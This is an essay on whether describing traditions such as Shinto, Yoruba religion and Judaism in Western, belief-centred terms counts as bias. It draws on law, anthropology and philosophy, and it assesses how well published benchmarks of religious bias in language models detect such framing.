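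The category could also help people at the bottom of the caste system. Members of the Swaminarayan movement argued in India's courts that they were not Hindus, so a law opening Hindu temples to the castes once called untouchable did not apply to their temples. In 1966 the Supreme Court ruled that they were Hindus and that the law applied. The judges noted that Hinduism has no single prophet, god or dogma, and described it as "a way of life and nothing more". They still needed the category to decide the case, even though Hinduism did not fit the template.

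According to an article from E-International Relations, non-Western religions often reorganised themselves along lines similar to Western churches. A description that was wrong in 1800 may therefore be right about some people now. For example, an account of Hinduism that begins with the Vedas and one God would fit a member of the Arya Samaj quite well, but it would be a poor guide to a village festival for a local goddess.

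### How Japan acquired a word for religion

In *The Invention of Religion in Japan* (2012), Jason Ānanda Josephson argues that Japanese had no equivalent of "religion" before the mid-nineteenth century. It had words for Buddhist schools, teachings and rites, but no general term that covered Buddhism, Christianity and the worship of kami as examples of the same thing.

Translators needed a Japanese word for "religion" when an 1858 treaty granted Americans in Japan the free exercise of theirs. They tried several expressions, many of which meant something closer to "sect" or "sect law". In the 1870s *shūkyō*, an old and uncommon Buddhist compound for the teachings of a school, became the standard term. Chinese adopted the same characters as *zongjiao*. The second character, *kyō*, means "teaching", so the new word emphasised doctrine from the start.

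In Josephson's account, Japanese officials had some say in what the word "religion" would cover, so the category was not simply a Western imposition. Buddhism and Christianity counted as religions. Many spirit mediums and healers were classed as superstition, which the state could suppress. Shrine rites counted as neither, so the state could treat them as a civic duty even though the 1889 constitution promised freedom of religion.

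The boundary moved again after 1945, when the Allied occupation ended state support for shrines and most registered as religious bodies. It is still unsettled. The city of Tsu paid Shinto priests to bless the site of a new gymnasium, and a resident sued. In 1977 a majority of Japan's Supreme Court ruled that the payment did not breach the separation of state and religion, because the ceremony was essentially a secular custom.

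People outside Europe also compared ways of worship. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites research on general terms comparable to "religion" in medieval China and medieval Islam, long before the colonial period. Josephson's evidence shows that *shūkyō* carried new assumptions into Japan, but it doesn't rule out that Japan had religion before 1858 because, as with belief, people can have religion without having a word for it.

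### Religion as a belief system in law

Courts have to decide what counts as a religion even though scholars disagree, because a prisoner's diet, a charity's taxes or a couple's wedding may depend on the answer. Adenitire (2024), in *Religion as Liberal Politics*, finds that American and British judges generally treat religion as a system of beliefs about ultimate questions, with or without a god.

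Adenitire observes that the judges in two cases about religious status were in effect asking how closely a group resembled religions they already knew. In a 1981 American case, the prisoner Frank Africa asked for a raw-food diet as a minister of a group called MOVE. Judge Adams looked for ultimate questions, a comprehensive belief system, and outward signs such as clergy, ceremonies and holidays, and found none of them to a sufficient degree in MOVE. In 2013 the UK Supreme Court considered whether couples could legally marry in a Scientology chapel. Lord Toulson described religion as "a spiritual or non-secular belief system", and Scientology qualified.

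Adenitire thinks that scholars who trace this concept to Protestantism are only partly right. Calvin treated religion as a body of doctrine that believers should know, but he would never have accepted a religion without God. Adenitire attributes the part of the definition that allows this to liberalism, which commits the state to treating citizens equally whether or not their outlook includes a deity.

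Groups have good reasons to claim the category of religion. Santería is a Cuban tradition with Yoruba roots, and some practitioners in Florida incorporated in 1973 as the Church of the Lukumi Babalu Aye. When the church planned a house of worship in Hialeah, the city banned animal sacrifice. The US Supreme Court unanimously struck down the bans in 1993. "Church" is not a Yoruba category, but the name and the legal form probably made the claim easier for judges to recognise.

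The same court had been less help to the Yurok, Karuk and Tolowa peoples of northern California. They objected to a government road through mountains where they held ceremonies. In 1988 the justices accepted that the road could devastate those practices, but allowed it, partly because nobody would be forced to act against their beliefs. The law could protect convictions that people carry with them more easily than a ceremony that has to happen on a particular mountain. (Congress later protected the area, and the road was never finished.)

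Taking belief out of the definition would not necessarily help minorities. Adenitire argues that the law in Egypt and Iran treats religion as an identity that people mostly receive at birth, whatever they believe or do. Egypt recognises only Islam, Christianity and Judaism on official documents. Baha'is there have had to claim one of the three or accept a dash on their identity cards. A definition based on belief at least allows people to leave a religion or start one.

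### Is "practice" or "culture" any less Western?

Teachers have reasons to keep the paradigm. Students expect it, and in *The Persistence of the World Religions Paradigm* Owen recalls being discouraged from changing two courses called World Religions 1 and 2, partly because of market expectations. When Owen organised an introductory course by theme instead, many students panicked. In parts of southern Africa, where schools had long taught Christianity as the truth, Chidester reports that educators welcomed "world religions" as a way to bring other traditions, including African ones, into the classroom.

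Some form of comparison is surely necessary, but it doesn't have to use this template. One alternative in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is to list features that religions often have, such as worship rituals, ethical norms, belief in unseen powers and a sense of community, and to require a religion to have only some of them. No single feature, including belief, is essential. This works better for Shinto, but someone still has to choose the features, and these tend to come from the most familiar religions.

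Critics of creed-centred accounts of religion often prefer to start from practice. Yet the contrast between belief and practice has a Christian history too. By Luther's time, catechisms divided the Christian life into creed, cult (meaning worship) and code, so a writer who turns from belief to ritual may still be using Christian categories. A description of practice also can't leave out the mind entirely, because a bow at a shrine and a bow to a neighbour may look much the same and differ partly in what the person thinks she is doing.

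"Culture" is no more neutral a term than "religion". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it raises the same problems of definition, and its modern sense is also largely European. Japanese writers had to adapt an old word, *bunka*, to translate it. The boundaries between cultures can be just as artificial. "Yoruba" once referred mainly to the people of the Oyo kingdom, and nineteenth-century missionaries and converts did much to extend it to their neighbours. Calling a rite "culture" can also change its legal position, as in the Tsu case.

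Every available category developed in a particular historical setting, so the choice between them has to depend on the tradition being described. "Practice" is a better starting point than "belief" for Shinto, but probably a worse one for the Arya Samaj, which asks its members to accept ten stated principles.

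## When is it a bias to describe a tradition in outsiders' terms?

Every available category has a history, so an outside origin alone doesn't make a description biased. Anthropologists call a description *emic* if it uses categories that insiders use and recognise, and *etic* if it uses an observer's categories, chosen for comparison or explanation.

### Sounds, calves and shoes

The American linguist Kenneth Pike coined "emic" and "etic" in the 1950s by removing "phon" from "phonemic" and "phonetic". Phonetics classifies the sounds of human speech in general, whereas phonemics works out which differences between sounds matter to the speakers of one language. Mostowlansky and Rota (2020), in *Emic and etic*, give the example of "rip" and "lip", which English speakers hear as different words. The same speakers treat a Scot's *r* and a Londoner's *r* in "great" as one sound, although the two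 sound quite different. Japanese does not use the contrast between *r* and *l*, so a transcriber who kept choosing between the two letters would record a distinction that no Japanese speaker was making.

Pike extended the idea to all behaviour. Visitors to a Shinto shrine usually clap twice when they pray. At a Shinto funeral, mourners make the same movement but stop their hands just before they make a sound. An observer with a standard form for recording gestures might write "claps, quietly" and miss that the silence marks mourning. Pike saw the form as only a starting point. The observer would keep refining the etic description until an emic one replaced it, though Pike doubted that anyone would ever finish.

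In the 1960s, the anthropologist Marvin Harris adopted the terms "emic" and "etic" for a different purpose. Harris (1976), in *History and Significance of the Emic/Etic Distinction*, held that etic categories are those that scientific observers find appropriate, whether or not the people described would accept them, and that etic research should lead to etic findings. His best-known case came from southern India, where farmers said they fed male and female calves alike and the males were simply weaker. Figures showed that male calves were much more likely to die. Harris concluded that the farmers, who had no use for male draught animals and whose religion forbade slaughter, were starving the male calves by pulling them off their mothers' teats. A researcher who relied only on the farmers' account would have missed this.

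Harris also described a small Brazilian town where some children came to school wearing only one shoe. He could reasonably have guessed that they preferred to go barefoot and that one shoe was better than two. When he asked, the families said that brothers and sisters were sharing a pair to save money. An observer can count shoes or dead calves without asking anyone, but has to ask people before saying what they think they are doing.

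As Harris pointed out, insiders give etic descriptions when they answer in the observer's categories. A Japanese schoolteacher who fills in the world religions template for Shinto is doing this, much as Idowu did when he used an imported outline to describe Yoruba religion. So a model's answer is not emic just because Japanese people wrote some of its training data.

Pike and Harris debated in 1988 before about 600 anthropologists in Phoenix, Arizona. *Emics and Etics* (1990), which Headland, Pike and Harris edited, contains their opening essays and replies. Pike argued that scholars' categories are only the emics of the scholarly community. Harris answered that this view would end all hope of a science of social life. He thought scientists' categories had a special status because they serve theories that others can test across cultures.

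Pike was right about where categories come from. Christians used "founder" and "scripture" as insiders' terms before anyone made them headings in a comparative table. But Harris was right that a category's origin does not settle whether it is useful. "Deaths of calves by sex" was an outsider's category, and it was informative. "Scripture" should also be judged by its usefulness, and in the Yoruba case it obscured more than it showed.

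### From an imposed etic to a derived one

John Berry, a Canadian cross-cultural psychologist, treated emic and etic research as stages of the same project. Berry, in *Imposed Etics—Emics—Derived Etics* (1989), set out a sequence that runs roughly as follows:

1. A researcher takes a concept or test from one culture and applies it to another without checking that it fits. This is an imposed etic.
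2. The researcher then studies the second culture in its own terms, to find out which concepts people there use. This is the emic stage.
3. The researcher compares the two sets of concepts. Where they overlap, a revised concept that fits both becomes a derived etic. Where they do not, the comparison has to stop.

More recently, Berry (2019), in *Culture + Behaviour + Comparison = Cross-Cultural Psychology*, recommended that researchers start with the culture by reading ethnographies and doing fieldwork, often with anthropologists or linguists, before they form hypotheses. They should then adapt their tests to each setting before comparing cultures.

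Personality testing in China went through all three stages. Psychologists first translated American questionnaires. Healthy Chinese respondents tended to score high on the depression scale, which suggested a problem with the test or its American norms. In the 1990s the Hong Kong psychologist Fanny Cheung and colleagues built a new questionnaire from Chinese novels, proverbs and people's descriptions of themselves and others. It covered topics such as harmony, "face" and the exchange of favours. Several of these formed a cluster, which the team named Interpersonal Relatedness, outside the five broad traits of the standard Western model. The team then gave an English version to people in Singapore and the United States and found the cluster there too, which suggested that the Western questionnaires had been missing something about Americans as well.

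Something similar might happen if a scholar of religion surveyed Catholic parishes with a questionnaire built around Shinto's concern with ritual washing and sacred places. The answers could bring up the holy water at the church door and the ground that bishops consecrate, which a survey that began with the creed might miss.

### The rule "use only insiders' terms"

Writers can't reliably avoid an imposed etic by using only insiders' terms, because insiders disagree about which terms are right. A member of the Arya Samaj and a villager who worships a local goddess are both Hindus, but they would give a writer incompatible instructions. It also isn't always clear who counts as an insider. Mostowlansky and Rota cite George Chryssides and Stephen Gregg, who find a range of positions between belonging to a religious community and not belonging.

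Some traditions have also adopted outsiders' terms as their own. In 1881 the American Henry Steel Olcott published a *Buddhist Catechism* for Sri Lanka. He took its question-and-answer form from Christian teaching and wrote it partly to counter missionary schools. A leading Sri Lankan monk, Hikkaduwe Sumangala, approved the text, and generations of Buddhist children learned from it. A rule against borrowed categories would therefore forbid the way some Buddhists now describe their own religion.

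Describing a tradition by its insiders' principles can also hide changes in how people live. Harris recounts how two anthropologists differently classified households on the Micronesian island of Truk in which a married man lived with his father in the home of the father's mother-in-law. John Fischer counted this as living with the father's side, but Ward Goodenough counted it as living with the mother's side because the Trukese traced descent through women and saw residence that way. Harris thought Fischer's classification at least as good, since living arrangements on Truk were changing. Goodenough's classification followed the islanders' principles but made that change harder to see.

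The most serious difficulty is that comparison needs shared terms. English uses "uncle" for both a mother's brother and a father's brother, but many languages have a separate word for each. To compare such systems, anthropologists use a list of distinctions that goes back to Alfred Kroeber, including generation, sex and relative age, and check which ones each language marks. Families don't think of their relatives as a set of variables, but the list lets a researcher describe English and other languages in the same terms, without treating English as the standard.

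Jonathan Z. Smith, whose criticism of the list of world religions appeared earlier, defended the use of outsiders' terms in the study of religion. In *Religion, Religions, Religious* (1998), he argued that "religion" is a scholars' term, which scholars may define to suit their purposes, as linguists do with "language". In *Drudgery Divine* (1990), he explained that a comparison always involves more than two items and has the form "A resembles B more than C with respect to D", where the scholar chooses D. On this view, a scholar may compare Shinto and Christianity with respect to doctrine, provided that the scholar states that respect and has a reason for choosing it.

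That is a good defence of comparative research, but it is weaker for a chatbot's answers. Someone who types "What is Shinto?" has not asked for a comparison and may not realise if the answer makes one.

### Could two peoples have wholly separate concepts?

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), the philosopher Donald Davidson argued against the idea that different peoples live in different conceptual worlds. A more radical critic might use that idea to claim that no account in English could be faithful to Shinto. Davidson reasoned that if two peoples had wholly different concepts, neither could translate the other's language. But an interpreter who could translate nothing would have no good evidence that the other people's noises were a language at all.

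Partial failure of translation does not support the idea of separate conceptual schemes either. An interpreter has to start by assuming that speakers are mostly right about obvious things around them, which is known as the principle of charity. Davidson imagined a companion who sees a ketch and admires the "yawl", which is a different kind of two-masted sailing boat. The companion may have misjudged the position of a mast or may use the word "yawl" differently. A listener can tell which only because the two of them agree about so much else. We can therefore identify differences only against a background of agreement, and no evidence would ever force us to conclude that someone has a separate scheme. Davidson thought the whole idea of a scheme was confused, so he did not conclude that everyone shares one.

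He also noticed that Benjamin Whorf, who had argued that the Hopi language contains a worldview quite alien to English speakers, explained Hopi sentences in English. Pouillon likewise explained four Dangaleat verbs in French.

Denson's *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme* uses the argument against the philosopher M. Beatrice Fazi's suggestion that a language model builds its own world, with no reference to anything outside it. Denson replies that a model's words are about the one world everybody shares. If so, readers can check an answer about shrines against what happens at shrines.

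Davidson's argument therefore rules out the complaint that outsiders can never describe a tradition accurately, but outsiders can still translate it badly. Pouillon needed several pages to explain the four verbs, and a hasty translator could have rendered them all as "believe". The principle of charity may even encourage this mistake, because an interpreter who expects agreement could hear a prayer to a kami as a prayer to God. Further conversation would probably correct the error, but someone who reads one paragraph from a chatbot may never have that conversation.

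### How a borrowed category might wrong people

Some philosophers think that a poor stock of concepts can be unjust as well as inaccurate. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), Miranda Fricker described "hermeneutical injustice", which occurs when a group has had too little part in shaping a society's shared concepts, so its members cannot make sense of an important experience or explain it to others. Her main example was Carmita Wood, who left a job at Cornell University in the 1970s because a professor kept molesting her. Wood applied for unemployment benefit but could give only "personal reasons" for leaving, and the claim failed. The term "sexual harassment" did not exist until a group of women who met to discuss such cases came up with it.

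Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024), in *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, contrast this with testimonial injustice, in which prejudice leads people to disbelieve a speaker. They also borrow the philosopher José Medina's distinction between groups that others fail to see and groups that others see but misunderstand. Conceptual framing bias is closer to misunderstanding, since the belief answer does discuss Shinto.

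Fricker's account fits imperfectly here, because Wood lacked a word, while a Yoruba diviner has plenty of words for divination that outsiders lack. *A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI* (Mollema, 2025) lists a closer match, contributory injustice, in which listeners refuse to use suitable concepts that already exist. The California road case, in which the law made little allowance for a ceremony tied to a place, is fairly close to this.

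Mollema adds a new item to the list, "generative hermeneutical erasure". He argues that language models repeat the concepts that are most common in their training data and present them as neutral. As people come to rely on the models, less common ways of making sense of life may fade. His example is the Akan people of Ghana, who use four concepts with no direct English equivalent:

- *okra*, that which gives life to the body
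- *sunsum*, a force that activates a person
- *mogya*, blood, as the social nature of a human being
- *ntoro*, a spiritual element that a father passes on to his children

In July 2025 Mollema asked ChatGPT four questions, including "What gives life to the body?" and "How does fatherhood shape children?" None of the answers mentioned the Akan concepts. A model may well be able to define *okra* on request, but Mollema considers this irrelevant because the model does not use the concept by default. However, he does not think it should answer in Akan terms by default.

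Mollema's example is weak evidence because he reports only one day's questions to one chatbot, and the questions he prints are in English, with nothing to suggest Ghana. None of the answers was about the Akan, so they show an omission, which is weaker than a distortion. In another of his examples, the Chinese model DeepSeek refuses to say who the dissident artist Ai Weiwei is, which looks more like censorship than a clash of concepts.

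In *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (natural language processing), Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) tried to make such claims easier to check. They define erasure through six components, which anyone alleging erasure should specify. The table applies these components to the belief answer about Shinto.

| Component | What the critic must specify | The belief answer |
|---|---|---|
| Target | What has lost prominence | Shrine visits, festivals and neighbourhood ties |
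| Object of analysis | Where to look for the loss | The text of the answer |
| Background conditions | The past pattern that ought not to recur | Describing religions through a Christian outline |
| Base knowledge | What the text should reflect | What participants and specialists know about Shinto |
| Alternative | A better text | Something nearer the shrine answer |
| De-emphasis | How the text falls short of the alternative | It leaves out the visits and leads with gods and books |

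Whether such a description counts as biased depends mostly on the background conditions, which critics can dispute. A critic concerned about Japan's pre-war policy on shrines would identify a different pattern, and the shrine answer might then be the one that repeats it.

Liu and colleagues used their definition to review nine NLP papers on erasure. Most recognised that erasure reinforces some existing pattern of power, but several did not specify which groups hold that power and which lack it. Few described what a better output would look like. One study compared the probability that a model would complete "I am from" with each country's name to that country's share of the world's English speakers. Liu and colleagues could not tell why the two figures should match. They credit Mollema with addressing the question of what a better output would be, but he does not answer it. Neuman (2026),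 in *Justice After Identity*, argues more generally that any judgement of bias presupposes a standard for what the output should have been.

The case for injustice also depends on facts that none of these authors measured. Mollema's prediction holds only if people absorb a model's categories, Akan speakers would otherwise have kept using their own, and the loss harms them. All of this may be true, but finding out would take repeated surveys of Akan speakers, including some who rarely use chatbots. A critic can show that an answer misdescribes a tradition without knowing whether any of this is true, so a standard for bias should not depend on proof of harm.

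### A working standard

The standard proposed here is not Berry's, Smith's or Fricker's, though it owes something to each of them. An outside category counts as biased when a text:

- does not disclose that the category comes from outside,
- applies it unevenly across traditions, and
- loses distinctions that matter to insiders.

All three conditions must hold for the description to be a bias. The first follows from Smith's defence of comparison. A writer who says they are comparing Shinto and Christianity with respect to doctrine has told readers which framing to allow for, and a phrase as short as "in Christian terms" is enough.

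Uneven application is harder to recognise when it comes from using one tradition's headings to describe another. Writers often mention that Shinto has no founder, but they hardly ever mention that Christianity has no kami for each district, or that most churches do not ask worshippers to rinse their mouths. If a category is a real tool of comparison, like Kroeber's list, using it should not require treating one tradition as the normal case.

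The third condition comes from Pike. A description loses a distinction when it merges things that insiders keep apart, as a careless transcription of English might spell "rip" and "lip" the same way. A description can also link things that need not go together, such as visiting a shrine and holding beliefs about Amaterasu. Because insiders disagree, a critic has to say which insiders draw the distinction. Experiments would have to measure how far readers agree when they apply this standard.

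The standard is deliberately strict. A text that openly uses a Christian outline and then misdescribes Shinto is not biased by this test, but it may still be a bad description. All comparison ignores some differences, so comparative scholarship would be nearly impossible if every lost distinction counted as bias.

#### "Buddhist theology"

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about Buddhism and it replies that "Buddhist theology teaches rebirth". "Theology" comes from the Greek word for a god, and many readers will expect a god at the centre of the doctrine. Buddhist texts contain many gods, but these gods die and are reborn like everyone else, and they need the Buddha's teaching. The category is biased by the working standard because it blurs the distinction between gods and buddhas, which matters a good deal to Buddhists, because nothing in the answer marks the term as borrowed, and because the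 borrowing goes one way, since writers rarely call Christian teaching "Christian dharma".

*Buddhist Theology* (2000), edited by Roger Jackson and John Makransky, uses the same phrase as its title and passes the test. Its contributors, Buddhist scholars in Western universities, wanted a name for critical thinking from within their tradition, as opposed to research that sets aside whether Buddhism is true. They openly discussed the awkwardness of the word "theology" and used it to preserve this distinction, which mattered to them.

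#### "Jewish faith"

The common, polite phrase "members of the Jewish faith" implies that belief makes a person Jewish. Under traditional Jewish law, however, the child of a Jewish mother is Jewish regardless of belief. A 2020 Pew Research Center survey found that 27% of Jewish adults in the United States, about 1.5 million people, did not identify with any religion. A chatbot that counted all American Jews as "members of the Jewish faith" would assign these people a religion they say they do not have. It would also be using a category that suits Christianity much better, because someone who gives up Christian belief usually stops counting as a Christian. If the chatbot did not explain the phrase, this use would meet all three conditions.

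Yet some Jews have chosen the phrase "Jewish faith" for themselves. In 1893 German Jews founded the Central Association of German Citizens of the Jewish Faith to fight antisemitism and defend their civil rights. The name reflected their view that they were German by nationality and differed from their neighbours only in religion. Zionists, who held that Jews were a nation, rejected that view. Using "Jewish faith" in a summary of the association's position would report one side of a disagreement among Jews. Using it to answer "What makes someone Jewish?" would present that side's view without mentioning the disagreement.

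## What do tests of religious bias in language models measure?

A chatbot that called every American Jew a member of "the Jewish faith" would pass nearly all the published tests of religious bias. Few such tests exist. Carty, Fulda and Reade (2026), in *Religious Bias in LLMs is Significantly Understudied*, reviewed more than 12,000 papers on bias in language models and found that religion had received far less attention than other kinds of bias. Baylor University reports that 0.2% of the papers, or about 25, address religious bias. Deseret News' *Studies find religious bias in AI models* (2026) gives fewer than .02% of over 12,800, which would be two papers at most. The higher figure is more plausible because it is easy to name more than two such papers. According to the G20 Interfaith Forum's *AI and Benchmarks*, the count covers papers focused primarily on religion, so it would leave out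 general bias tests that contain a few items on religion.

One way to find out what a test measures is to work out how a model with a known fault would score on it. Suppose a model describes every tradition politely and favours none, but its descriptions are all creed-centred. It explains Shinto, Yoruba religion and Judaism mainly in terms of what their followers believe.

### Hostility and stereotypes

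The early tests measured hostility. In 2021 Abubakar Abid, Maheen Farooqi and James Zou gave GPT-3, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT, the opening of a sentence about two Muslims and let it write the rest. Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) report in *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* that 66% of the completions about Muslims involved violence, compared with 5% to 15% for Christians, Jews, Buddhists and others.

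Three general benchmarks from the same period include religion among other categories:

- StereoSet offers a model a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and an irrelevant way to continue a text, and records which it finds most probable.
- CrowS-Pairs contains 1,508 pairs of sentences, 105 of them about religion. The two sentences in a pair differ mainly in the group they mention, and testers check whether the model finds the more stereotyped one likelier.
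- BBQ describes a situation involving two people from different groups and asks which of them did something discreditable. In half the items the text does not contain the answer, so a model that names either person is guessing.

The polite model that explains religions by their beliefs would do well on all of these tests, because it writes nothing violent about Muslims and has no tendency to favour stereotypes. The tests don't measure how a model explains religions.

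*Divine LLaMAs* (2024), by Flor Miriam Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, came closer to the question of categories. The team asked models which emotions followers of six religions would feel in various situations. The models gave more varied answers for the main religions of the United States and Europe, stereotyped Hinduism and Buddhism, and often refused to answer about Jews and Muslims. This test can detect misdescriptions such as one-dimensional descriptions of Buddhists, but it would miss a creed-centred model that gave every religion an equally varied range of emotions. The study also assumes that a religion prescribes beliefs and values to its followers and so cultivates certain emotions in them, which is itself a rather creed-centred premise.

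Language models still show hostility to religious groups. *MIRAGE* (2026) put 1,200 matched prompts to six leading models and found that anti-Muslim bias grew when the models reasoned step by step. When models made decisions as agents, outcomes differed by 9 to 22 percentage points on identical evidence, and the gap was worst in summaries of refugee claims. Bias of that kind could lead to someone being refused asylum, a much more serious harm than a misleading paragraph about Shinto. Tests for it are therefore worth having, even though they don't measure the categories models use to describe religions. The findings also give reason to doubt what David Wingate, who leads the CEFE-AI consortium's research, told Sinai and Synapses, an American organisation concerned with religion and science. He said that developers had largely removed the antisemitism and Islamophobia of early models.

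### Counting mentions of religion

CEFE-AI's AllFaith benchmark addresses the opposite worry, that models say too little about religion. In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) asked 27 models 150 questions that do not mention religion, on matters such as saving a marriage after an affair or whether friends may lie to each other. An LLM judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored the religious content of each answer from 0 to 4. The team then reduced the scores to 0 or 1, so any mention of a religion, religious practice or religious leader earned full credit.

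The average score was 0.084, which means that about one answer in twelve mentioned religion. The Americans in the consortium's survey each rated ten questions on whether they would expect an answer to refer to religion, and their average rating was close to "maybe", the middle of the scale. Axios reports that people expected religion in 59% of answers about grief, and the models mentioned it in 16%. For questions of personal ethics, such as lying to friends, the figures were 45% and 5%.

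This gap is large partly because the team started with 343 questions and kept the 150 that showed the greatest mismatch between human expectations and the models' answers. The benchmark therefore consists of cases where models mention religion less than people expect, and the score of 0.084 does not estimate how often they mention it in general.

Wingate and colleagues also conclude that models treat religion as a topic for abstract questions and neglect it as a help in daily life, but their paper contradicts itself on the evidence. One passage lists grief among the topics where models mentioned religion most, and another lists it among those where they mentioned it least. The figures in Axios fit the first passage better.

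The polite creed-centred model would score 0 if it never raised religion unprompted. If it ended every answer with "Many religions also have beliefs about this", it would score 1, the same as a model that suggested lighting a memorial candle or asking a neighbour to come to the temple. A brief mention of religion can earn the top mark. In a presentation to the G20 Interfaith Forum, CEFE-AI (2026) showed an answer about happiness that received this mark, with the rationale that it "includes a reference to Buddhism". The answer names Buddhism once, next to Stoicism, as a tradition concerned with the peace that comes when craving subsides.

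The researchers chose this bar deliberately. They write that they measured representation, not theological quality, and that a model may mention religion in a shallow or inappropriate way. They say later versions should use rubrics for particular traditions. They also object to treating religion as "merely abstract belief", because it shapes such things as ritual, community and family structure. So they share some of the concern about creed-centred answers, but their score cannot show whether an answer is creed-centred.

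The benchmark also has its own categories. About 1.2 million candidate questions came from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers told a model to keep only serious questions about matters such as death, guilt, suffering, meaning or another "ultimate life question", and to discard anything casual, low-stakes or procedural. The test that Judge Adams applied to MOVE also looked for ultimate questions. This filter would probably discard a question about what to take to the family grave in August, because it is procedural. Yet that is a very typical religious question in Japan, where many families visit their graves for the Bon festival.

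Universities and faith groups contributed some questions directly, and a few of these were more practical. The Jewish contributions covered dress codes at work and choosing a spouse. Of the 41 contributed questions in the final set, 26 came from Latter-day Saint materials and the rest from Protestant, Catholic and Jewish sources, with none from Muslim, Hindu or Buddhist groups.

In one sample exchange, someone tells GPT-5.4 that they made many mistakes in the past year and asks what to do. The model suggests sorting the mistakes, apologising to people and changing habits. Wingate and colleagues fault the answer for ignoring "confession, repentance, absolution, and forgiveness", which they attribute to Christian, Jewish, Muslim and other traditions. Repentance and forgiveness are important in all three religions, but absolution, in which a priest declares a penitent's sins forgiven, is a Christian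 rite with no equivalent in Judaism or Islam. A model that made the same attribution would be describing Judaism and Islam in Christian terms, and the benchmark would give it full credit.

#### When a mention counts as bias

A study of financial advice used nearly the reverse rule. In *When Personalization Becomes Bias*, Khan, Umer and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to advise clients on buying shares, a house or life insurance. The prompts identified the adviser and the client each as Christian, Muslim, Hindu or non-religious, which makes 16 pairings. The 432 answers work out to three for each combination of pairing, model and decision.

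The researchers judged only 12% to 18% of the answers unbiased, depending on the model and the decision. When adviser and client shared a religion, the answers almost always used explicitly religious language. Answers to non-religious clients often appealed to the adviser's faith. Gemini showed more bias than Grok, while ChatGPT was statistically similar to Grok. Answers about life insurance used more religious language than answers about shares.

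Khan and colleagues call this "framing bias", by which they mean tone, moral language and cultural references. They did not study whether the recommendations themselves changed, or whether the religious language suited the religion. Suppose an answer tells a Muslim client that Islam forbids *riba*, usually translated as interest, and suggests a suitable mortgage. The answer would presumably count as religiously framed, even though it makes good use of a category that Muslims themselves use. The polite creed-centred model's answer would also count as religiously framed if it told the client that Muslims believe in one God who rewards prudence, but it would look unbiased if it discussed only interest rates.

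The prompts make the result hard to interpret, because a model that receives two people's religions may reasonably infer that they matter. The evidence is stronger for the non-religious clients, who had given no sign of wanting an adviser's faith to play a part in a house purchase. Even so, AllFaith and the financial study could score the same sentence in opposite ways. Both depend on whether religion appears in an answer, which researchers can determine without examining how the answer describes it.

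### Encouragement to convert

CEFE-AI's second test compares religions with one another. Israelsen and colleagues simulated a user who has belonged to one religion for an entire life, now feels drawn towards another, and asks for the model's thoughts. They used 14 groups:

- Catholics, Evangelical Protestants and Mainline Protestants
- Sunni and Shiite Muslims
- Hindus, Buddhists and Sikhs
- Jews
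- Bahá'ís, Latter-day Saints and Jehovah's Witnesses
- atheists and agnostics

That gives 14 × 13 = 182 ordered pairs, and 20 models each answered once per pair, for a total of 3,640 answers. An LLM judge, GPT-5.4, rated each answer from 1 (strongly discourages the change) to 7 (strongly encourages it). Six people also rated a sample of 28 answers, and the judge's rating was within one point of their consensus in 88% of comparisons.

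For each religion *r*, the researchers averaged the ratings of answers about joining it, J(r), and about leaving it, L(r). The difference J(r) − L(r) shows whether a model favours the religion as a destination. A model's overall asymmetry is the average size of that difference, ignoring its sign:

Asymmetry = (1/14) × Σ |J(r) − L(r)|

A model that mildly discouraged every change, with a 3 each time, would have an asymmetry of zero, and so would one that strongly encouraged every change, with a 7. The researchers regard either policy as defensible. Every answer is about leaving one group and joining another, so the 14 differences for any model must add up to zero. The measure is therefore relative, and a model can favour Catholicism only by disfavouring at least one other group.

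Every model showed some asymmetry. On average they favoured Catholicism, the Bahá'í Faith and Sikhism, and disfavoured Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism. The odds that a model would encourage someone to leave were 58% higher for the Jehovah's Witnesses than for the Catholic Church, and the odds that it would encourage someone to join were 67% lower. All 20 models favoured Catholicism and disfavoured Jehovah's Witnesses, but the direction varied between models for many other groups. Buddhism was balanced on average only because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured it while Grok 4.20, GPT-5.4 and others disfavoured it. Grok 4.20 showed the strongest asymmetries. Anthropic's models tended to discourage all changes of affiliation, and the other models tended to encourage them.

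This is good evidence of attitudinal differences, and the scale of the test makes chance an unlikely explanation. It is harder to say whether the differences are unfair. Jehovah's Witnesses shun some former members, so a warning about the social consequences of leaving later is accurate and relevant. The paper leaves open whether the asymmetries amount to religious bias. Wingate was less cautious in the interview with Sinai and Synapses, where he called the unevenness indefensible and "essentially a form of bias".

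The polite creed-centred model would score almost perfectly, with an asymmetry near zero, but two of Grok 4.20's answers show that this would prove little. The judge gave a 2 to the answer advising caution to a Catholic drawn to Buddhism, with a warning against "spiritual tourism", and a 7 to the answer for a Buddhist drawn to Catholicism, in which listening to the feeling was described as brave. Despite the different scores, both answers contrast Catholic belief in a creator God and an enduring soul with the Buddhist teaching that there is no creator and no permanent self, and both present the decision as a choice between two visions of reality. Both mention meditation, but neither mentions that many Buddhists' religious lives consist largely of giving to monks, keeping festivals and honouring the dead.

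A developer could train Grok to give a 4 in both directions without changing that outline. The researchers chose these answers to illustrate unequal encouragement, so the answers do not show how common the outline is, and a question about changing religion may invite a comparison of doctrines. Still, the example contains a large attitudinal bias and probably a conceptual one, and the scoring detects only the attitudinal bias.

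#### Traditions that people are born into

The prompt doesn't use the word "conversion", but the whole design relies on the idea. It assumes that the user has one religion at a time, could join another by deciding to, and would leave the first by joining the second. This fits an Evangelical who becomes a Catholic very well, but it fits a Jewish user drawn to Buddhism less well, because that person remains Jewish under traditional Jewish law. The design also treats going from "Jewish to atheist" as a departure, though many Jews would not. Gemini 3.1 Pro sensibly told this user that there was no need to abandon a heritage. The human raters gave the answer 4.2 on average and the judge gave it 5, but a reader can't tell from either score that the answer questioned the premise.

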